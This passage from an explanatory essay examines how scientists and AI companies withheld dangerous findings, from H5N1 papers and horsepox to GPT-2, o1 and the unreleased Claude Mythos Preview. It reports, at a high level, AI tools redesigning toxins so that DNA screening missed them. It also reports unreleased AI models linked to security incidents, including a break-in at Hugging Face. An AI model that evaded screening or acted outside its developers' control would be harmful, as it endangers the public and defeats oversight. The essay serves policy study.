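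The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish them without the details that would help someone misuse the research. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers back. The journals wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

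A system for controlled access raised difficult legal questions, and the government never set one up. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured full publication, partly because nobody could build such a system quickly.

Without a system for sharing sensitive details only with approved readers, full publication can be the best remaining choice even when such sharing would be better. Suppose full publication would bring 10 units of benefit and 7 of expected harm, a net gain of 3. Cutting the details from the paper and sharing them only with approved readers would bring 9 units of benefit and 2 of harm, a net gain of 7. Cutting them without sharing them would bring 2 units of benefit and 1 of harm, a net gain of 1.

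The board reconsidered revised versions of the papers in March 2012. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains what had changed. The researchers had clarified their results, and the majority of the board now thought the papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. The board had also seen unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in nature, which suggested that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. Members also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information. The board said in a statement quoted by MDedge that this additional information had "changed the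 Board's risk/benefit calculation".

The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could still be used immediately to do harm, and that health agencies were not equipped to benefit from it soon. Michael Osterholm, who opposed publication, later complained in a letter that the meeting's agenda had been one-sided. All 18 voting members heard the same presentations, so if Osterholm was right, their votes were much weaker evidence than 18 independent judgements would have been.

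*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence. The dispute had kept the details out of the journals for about half a year.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had publicly promised to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days to give governments time to discuss the risks. They extended the pause several times and ended it in January 2013, although researchers in the United States or with American funding still had to wait for new government rules. As a form of abstaining, the moratorium prevented new findings, but it did not cover the two papers, both of which came out while it was in force.

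No signatory is publicly known to have broken the promise. In Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, groups usually failed when they did not know how much was enough, and the flu researchers did not know how long their pause would last. But the researchers were few, many knew one another, and their funders could punish defectors. Because they all stopped together, none of them fell behind the others by stopping.

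### One laboratory and one sequence

In October 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. The team believed that existing antitoxins would not work against it. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that the team kept the toxin's genetic sequence secret so that nobody could make it before an effective antitoxin was available.

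*The Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to release sequences, but it waived the rule for a paper that withheld them over security concerns. In *Redaction of sensitive data*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier life sciences paper that had left something out for that reason.

Arnon had consulted several federal agencies, according to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), and the journal's editors mentioned this in an editorial. The decision to withhold the sequence still seems to have been the laboratory's own. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote that one body involved had neither recommended withholding it nor placed conditions on publication.

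The laboratory gave up little by staying silent, because it still published two papers and got credit for the discovery. In the terms used for deferred credit, $\delta$ was close to 1, so even a small concern about the harm justified waiting. Rediscovery was also unlikely in the short run, since scientists had found the previous new type in 1970.

In 2015 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin found that an existing antitoxin did work against the toxin. CIDRAP reported that the toxin was less of a threat than the first papers had suggested.

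This doesn't mean that withholding the sequence was a mistake. Suppose a finding has a probability $q$ of being dangerous, publishing a dangerous finding costs society $H$, and delaying a harmless one until somebody has checked it costs $c$. Publishing now has an expected cost of $qH$, and waiting has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$. It is therefore better to wait if

$$\frac{H}{c} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

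If the finding has a 10% chance of being dangerous, waiting is worthwhile as long as the possible harm is more than nine times the loss from delay. The harm from a toxin with no known antidote could easily be that large.

The calculation assumes that somebody can check the finding during the delay. Outside scientists could not check it from the published papers alone, because the missing sequence was part of the evidence, so they needed help from the laboratory that had made the original claim. If whoever holds the withheld information refuses to help, a false alarm can last for as long as the information stays secret.

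### A paper that needed only one journal

In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta told a WHO advisory committee that they had made horsepox, an extinct virus, from synthetic DNA. Berger (2024) writes that they did so partly to show that it could be done. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the published methods would help someone recreate smallpox.

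Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) reported that two leading journals had rejected the paper by August 2017, and correctly predicted that it would be published anyway. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* recounts that some critics wrote to journals urging them not to publish it. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. The journal said its committee had unanimously agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to WORLD's *Home-grown smallpox*.

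In 1940 editors sent doubtful papers on fission to Gregory Breit's committee, so an author whom it turned down could not simply try another American journal. The journals that considered the horsepox paper had no common committee. If $a$ is 1 when the authors withhold a paper and 0 when they submit it, and $e_j$ is 1 when journal $j$ refuses it, then secrecy is

$$S = \max\left(a, \min_j e_j\right)$$

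Once the authors want to publish, a paper stays out of journals only if every journal they approach refuses it. Suppose each journal has a careful committee that wrongly accepts only 3% of harmful papers. If the committees err independently, a persistent author has a 9% chance of publishing a harmful paper with three journals to try and a 26% chance with ten. The risk is lower if journals apply the same standards, but an author can also bypass them by posting the paper online.

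Leading journals reject most papers they receive, often because the results are not new or interesting enough, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that the editor wanted the findings kept secret. An editor may reject a dangerous paper as uninteresting and give the next editor no warning.

Whether the paper did harm depends on what it added to public knowledge. "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field," Evans said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the techniques applied directly to smallpox and that the work had crossed a red line. Both may be right, since a paper can use only familiar techniques and still save a less expert reader a lot of work. But according to Kupferschmidt's *Critics see only risks, no benefits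 in horsepox paper* (2018), *Science* first reported the synthesis in July 2017. News of it was therefore already public, and *PLOS ONE* was deciding only whether to release the methods.

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the case was an example of the unilateralist's curse. Evans told the WHO committee what he had done, which is more consultation than the simplest version of the curse assumes, but the virus already existed by then.

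The criticism doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which had funded the horsepox work, later announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz, in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that nobody seemed to notice. If researchers expect criticism to fade like this, it will add little to the share of the harm that they bear themselves.

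### Repairing the screening software

Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. In 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the screening software did not detect it. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), a White House biosecurity official at the workshop advised Horvitz not to distribute his paper on the finding.

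The finding differed from the botulinum sequence because companies could repair the weakness it exposed. Horvitz's team told a few trusted contacts and formed a response group modelled on those that handle software flaws. Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within about two weeks. The group then tested the software on many more proteins and improved the fixes.

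Around July 2024 it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations, about the weakness and how to fix it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the confidential work took ten months.

Several competing companies and government offices kept the secret during that time. This was easier because any company that disclosed the weakness early would have exposed its own product. They also had a repair to wait for, as the software companies did when Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system.

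Wittmann said the team wrote a paper within a month, then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to include. Some advisers wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others wanted to share almost nothing. *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech. The reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld.

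### How IBBIS controls access

*Science* published the paper in October 2025 after the authors had found a way to share the sensitive material without making it public. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, holds the data and code and decides who may see them:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
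2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. It considers which of three tiers of material the researcher wants, ranked by how much each would help somebody trying to do harm.
3. An approved researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.
4. A rejected researcher receives the reasons and can challenge them.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said in the podcast that most people from a recognised institution with a good reason should be able to get access. The committee mainly looks for reasons to exclude someone. When sorting the material, the authors asked how much each part would add to what a malicious person could already do with publicly available tools.

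Microsoft paid for the scheme with an endowment, a fund meant to support it permanently, but has not said how large it is. An endowment gives Microsoft less influence than a yearly grant would, because the company can't threaten to stop paying if it dislikes a decision. If IBBIS closes, a trusted organisation is to take over the material. The rules also allow the material to be released once the risk has fallen.

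Even with permanent funding, the material may not stay secret, because every approved user is another person who could leak it. If 50 people have the most sensitive material and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is 78% over five years but only 8% over 50 years. The provision for releasing material that is no longer dangerous therefore matters more than a promise to guard it forever.

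IBBIS does not seem to have published figures for 2026 on how many people have applied or how many it has approved. But other researchers have begun to use it as a depository. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up study published in July 2026, also directs readers to IBBIS for its supplementary data. This shows that researchers find the arrangement useful, but not that the committee can tell honest applicants from dishonest ones.

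Others want to extend the approach. NTI's *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools*, published in January 2026, recommends tiered access to the tools themselves, based on each tool's risk. Crook and Pannu (2026) propose five levels of control for biological data, because the data used to train an AI model strongly affect what the model can do.

All these schemes become weaker if people can easily recreate what the schemes withhold. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can rebuild such tools from limited public information. If they can, a committee that refuses access to a tool may only delay a determined applicant.

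### Why one holder failed and another succeeded

The theory predicts that secrets last longer when they have few holders. The botulinum sequence fits this prediction, but the horsepox methods do not. They also belonged to one laboratory, and no competitor was known to be about to publish them. The important difference was that Arnon's team wanted to withhold the sequence, while Evans's team wanted to publish its methods. Having few holders removes much of the doubt about whether others will publish and prevents many accidental disclosures, but it doesn't help if the only holder prefers to publish.

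Evans's case seems to support the prediction that a holder with $p > h$ will reveal the secret unless somebody pays them not to or stops them. The journals that refused the paper could not prevent publication on their own. But Evans also said that the paper revealed nothing new, so he may have thought that society's loss, and therefore $h$, was close to zero. The record does not show whether he would have withheld the methods if he had agreed with his critics about the danger.

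The H5N1 teams were another small group whose findings became public, though neither team broke an agreement. Both waited for the board, and the secrecy ended because most of the board's members changed their minds. The board pooled judgements, which is the first job of a trusted aggregator, but it had no way to share the details safely. IBBIS does, but it cannot stop another team from publishing similar work.

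Promises worked when they covered the people whose cooperation was needed. The flu moratorium had named signatories, and the Microsoft group dealt directly with the companies whose software needed fixing. By contrast, critics of the horsepox paper wrote to individual journals but did not get a commitment from all of them.

Microsoft's endowment pays the body that guards the material, not the people who discovered it, so none of the four cases tested whether paying researchers would persuade them to withhold their work. Credit mattered more than money. A journal that insists on complete data makes authors choose between withholding and recognition, while the exceptions for the botulinum and protein design papers let authors have both. Such an exception would matter most to someone like Evans, who had little to lose from disclosure and wanted a published paper, though he might still have refused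 to leave out methods he considered well known. Microsoft believes that no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access before 2025, so Evans probably didn't have that option when he was looking for a publisher.

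## AI models and training methods held back since 2018

AI researchers depend less on journals than biologists do, because they can post a paper or a trained model online themselves. They can also disclose only part of their work, such as a description of a model without its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and share copies.

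### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. In *2018 Update*, the institute's director, Soares (2018), worried that ideas for making AI easier to control could also help people build more powerful AI. He thought some safety ideas might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but can't speed up a calculation, and these would be harmless to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but which researchers relied on when they developed the software that can. Soares thought it could take years to learn which kind a new idea was.

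Soares had other reasons for withholding MIRI's research. Its researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to judge the danger of an idea before telling a colleague about it, and writing for outsiders took time. But he expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, get feedback and raise money. He also accepted that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely somebody else was to find the same things.

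Money was not a serious problem for MIRI. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), donors had given about $6.4 million by December 2020, most of it from one foundation. Because donors would pay for research they couldn't read, MIRI could survive without publishing, which kept its $p$ low. The research had "largely failed", meaning that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top priority.

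Only MIRI is known to have whatever it found, and outsiders can't tell whether another group has since published an equivalent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, suggested in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's secrecy policy would be useful partly because it would show what happens when a group takes such a step. The policy has shown that donors will support private research, but it has shown very little about whether secrecy protects anyone, because outsiders can't tell whether MIRI was withholding anything dangerous.

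### GPT-2 and its replications

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks, partly through agreements with four outside institutions.

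OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked, so teams with enough computing power could build their own versions. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and nobody had yet released a full-size copy. Several organisations were also holding back other large models. OpenAI found it difficult to talk with other groups because the conversations required candour about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. A trusted aggregator might have helped with both problems.

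Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a full-size replication of GPT-2. This was about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had never worked on language models before and that the training used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided. They said they released the replication because so many people could replicate GPT-2 that withholding it was pointless, and because large language models were the best tool for detecting text written by other models.

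The students had built on the code for Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Grover's creators had withheld its largest version at first, but the code they shared made it cheaper for the students to replicate GPT-2. They also let the public use Grover through a website. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, observed that companies were withholding their full-size models while free websites offered simplified versions of the same services.

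Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had earlier announced that he would release his own replication on 1 July. He published a long defence of the plan and invited people to change his mind. OpenAI staff talked with him for an hour but did not persuade him. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI and decided to withhold the model.

Leahy still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2 itself. But he explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, excerpted in a LessWrong discussion of the same name, that he had come to think researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. He blamed competition for making this hard: "Your career can depend on being the first to publish a result". Shlegeris later said he would not have contacted Leahy if the plan had been private. Announcing a plan to publish can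 therefore give others a chance to object, although it also reveals that someone else has the research.

Leahy gave up less by withholding his model than it first appeared. He reported in *Addendum* that his copy was much weaker than OpenAI's model. On a standard text-prediction test, where a lower score is better, it scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, though he thought it might save somebody time in building a better model. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the disappointing result had made withholding more attractive, because releasing a weak model would have brought him little credit.

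The case fits the minimum rule well. Most of the groups that replicated GPT-2 kept their copies private, but one release was enough to make a copy public. The case also fits the prediction that promises must reach every holder. Leahy talked with OpenAI at length, while the Brown students say they tried several times, without success, to contact GPT-2's authors about technical details. But a conversation might not have changed the students' minds, because they believed that publishing would help defenders.

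Withholding the largest version of GPT-2 may have done little good. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse after nine months. In a survey, people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Solaiman and colleagues had found some people discussing misuse online, but they attributed this to news coverage of GPT-2's announcement, and the discussion soon declined. If they were right, OpenAI's warning was itself a small attention hazard, because it led some people to consider misuse.

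Withholding also brought publicity. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many language researchers reacted badly, and some claimed OpenAI had withheld the model to get into the news. A defender could answer that withholding GPT-2 was practice for more dangerous models. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which includes OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a useful experiment".

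Any protection would have been temporary, because the cost of replication fell quickly. By 2024, almost any programmer could rediscover what only a well-funded team could have in 2019. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that a model like GPT-2 cost about $20 to train by June 2024. That is 99.96% less than the students' $50,000 under five years earlier, which means the cost halved about every five months.

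A leak can also end a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a website before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Reasoning models and trade secrets

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and that more training and longer reasoning both improved results. It did not give enough detail for others to copy the method. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought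 models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on the reasoning.

Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model and explained how it had trained it. The basic method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is simple. For each question with a checkable answer, the model writes a group of 16 attempts. A program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, mostly for whether the final answer is correct, and compares it with the rest of the group:

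$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Nobody has to write example solutions for the system to imitate. In a later revision of the paper, DeepSeek reports that this training raised its model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1 on the same competition.

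DeepSeek may not have found exactly the method OpenAI used, but the public got one that worked about as well. The four months are counted from OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI had kept its method secret for longer than that. The announcement may also have helped competitors by confirming that the approach worked.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules. Generative AI papers that it considered strategic could face a six-month embargo, and researchers had to pass more internal review. The purpose was mainly to protect Google's competitive position. There is no public list of the papers, so nobody can measure how long other laboratories took to publish the same results.

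The o1 case suggests that competitors with enough money and talent can reproduce a valuable method within months, which is evidence about the rate of rediscovery, $r$. DeepMind's embargo shows that an employer can delay a paper whose authors want to publish it, much as Gregory Breit's committee could in 1940. An employer can do this more reliably than a journal because it controls the authors' jobs and computers.

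These cases provide much less evidence about whether companies would stay silent to protect the public. OpenAI and Google withheld their methods because they expected to gain from it. DeepSeek did not break an agreement by publishing, and nobody had shown that its method was too dangerous to release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so they could fix their software first. Schneier and Lie (2026) report in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. OpenAI soon restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model for similar reasons.

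Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they objected that a private company was deciding whose software to protect first. Anthropic had mostly given access to the model to organisations that make widely used products. Specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems might find flaws that neither the model nor Anthropic's staff would find alone, and an attacker with that expertise could do the same. Schneier and Lie wanted these specialists and academic researchers to have access too. Wider access would help more defenders but also raise the risk of misuse and leaks.

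How long the restriction protected anyone depends on what counts as an equivalent model. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models within days of the announcement. But checking a known example is easier than searching millions of lines of code, so those models may not have been able to find the flaws unaided. Public models also missed most of the flaws in the later test of Mythos-linked bugs.

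Models with downloadable weights matter most here, because nobody can recall them. On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have arrived in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, so matching it may have taken longer.

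A six-month delay is useful for software that its makers can repair. The median repair takes about 100 days, which leaves a couple of months for people to install it. The delay is much less useful to a hospital with equipment that nobody updates.

The general gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Neither figure includes unreleased models. If an unreleased model is six months ahead of the best public closed model, an open-weight equivalent is about nine months away, provided everyone keeps improving at the same pace.

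### Keeping models inside the company

By late 2026 some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their newest models could ever be released safely, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees wanted the companies to use their most advanced models only internally, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

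The journalist's sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But both companies responded. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Secrecy is enough to prevent most of the harm from a dangerous finding, but developers also have to keep a dangerous model under control, because it can act on other computers while they are testing or using it. Mills attributes several serious security incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

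A company can get credit for what a model does without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. As with the withheld cryptographic findings, this credit reduces what a company gains by releasing more.

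### Researchers' views on review before publication

In autumn 2019, while the debate about GPT-2 was still going on, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). A strong majority thought that institutions doing machine learning should review work for potential harms before publishing it.

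In spring 2023, a smaller survey asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices for the most advanced AI laboratories, including internal review before publication (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). Of the 92 people contacted, 51 replied, and on average they agreed with all 50 practices. They were a selected group already working on AI safety or governance, so their answers don't represent AI researchers in general.

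Both surveys are also too old to show what researchers think after the events of 2026. Supporting review in principle is easier than accepting a decision to withhold one's own paper. Even wide support for review would not keep a finding secret if one team that had it ignored the decision and published.

### When profit supports silence

A company's $p$ combines two effects that pull in opposite directions. Let $a$ be what it gains by publishing, such as reputation, new staff and outside developers who build on its work, and let $v$ be the commercial value of being the only one with the finding. Then

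$$p = a - v$$

If $a = 3$ and $v = 5$, the company would lose 2 units by publishing, so it will stay silent even if it cares nothing about the harm. But $v$ falls as competitors make the same discovery, even if they keep it secret too. Once $v$ falls to 1, the company gains 2 by publishing and will do so unless its own share of the harm is at least 2. Trade secrecy is therefore least dependable when many competitors already have the finding.

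Withholding also works better for a leader than for a challenger. OpenAI had an advantage to protect in 2024. DeepSeek had less to lose by sharing its method, and its release brought it worldwide attention.

| What was withheld | Time until others released an equivalent | Effect of profit on the holder |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research | Unknown | Small, since donors paid for private work |
| Full-size GPT-2 | About 6 months | Mixed, with publicity for withholding |
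| o1's training method | About 4 months | Favoured silence |
| Google DeepMind's strategic papers | Unknown | Favoured silence |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Possibly 6 to 7 months for open weights | Favoured secret weights but wider sales |

A company can sell the use of a model while keeping its weights and training method secret, so the company has a commercial reason to protect those secrets but also to let more customers use the model. Keeping the weights secret is not enough if the danger comes from what customers can do with the model, as with software attacks. Mills describes one compromise, in which companies would sell products for fields such as science and mathematics without giving customers the underlying model.

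Competition makes it harder to give up those sales. If two companies each have a dangerous model and would split the market if both released, they can face the same prisoner's dilemma as researchers who share credit. This may help explain why OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, since a limit on OpenAI alone would leave the sales to its competitors.
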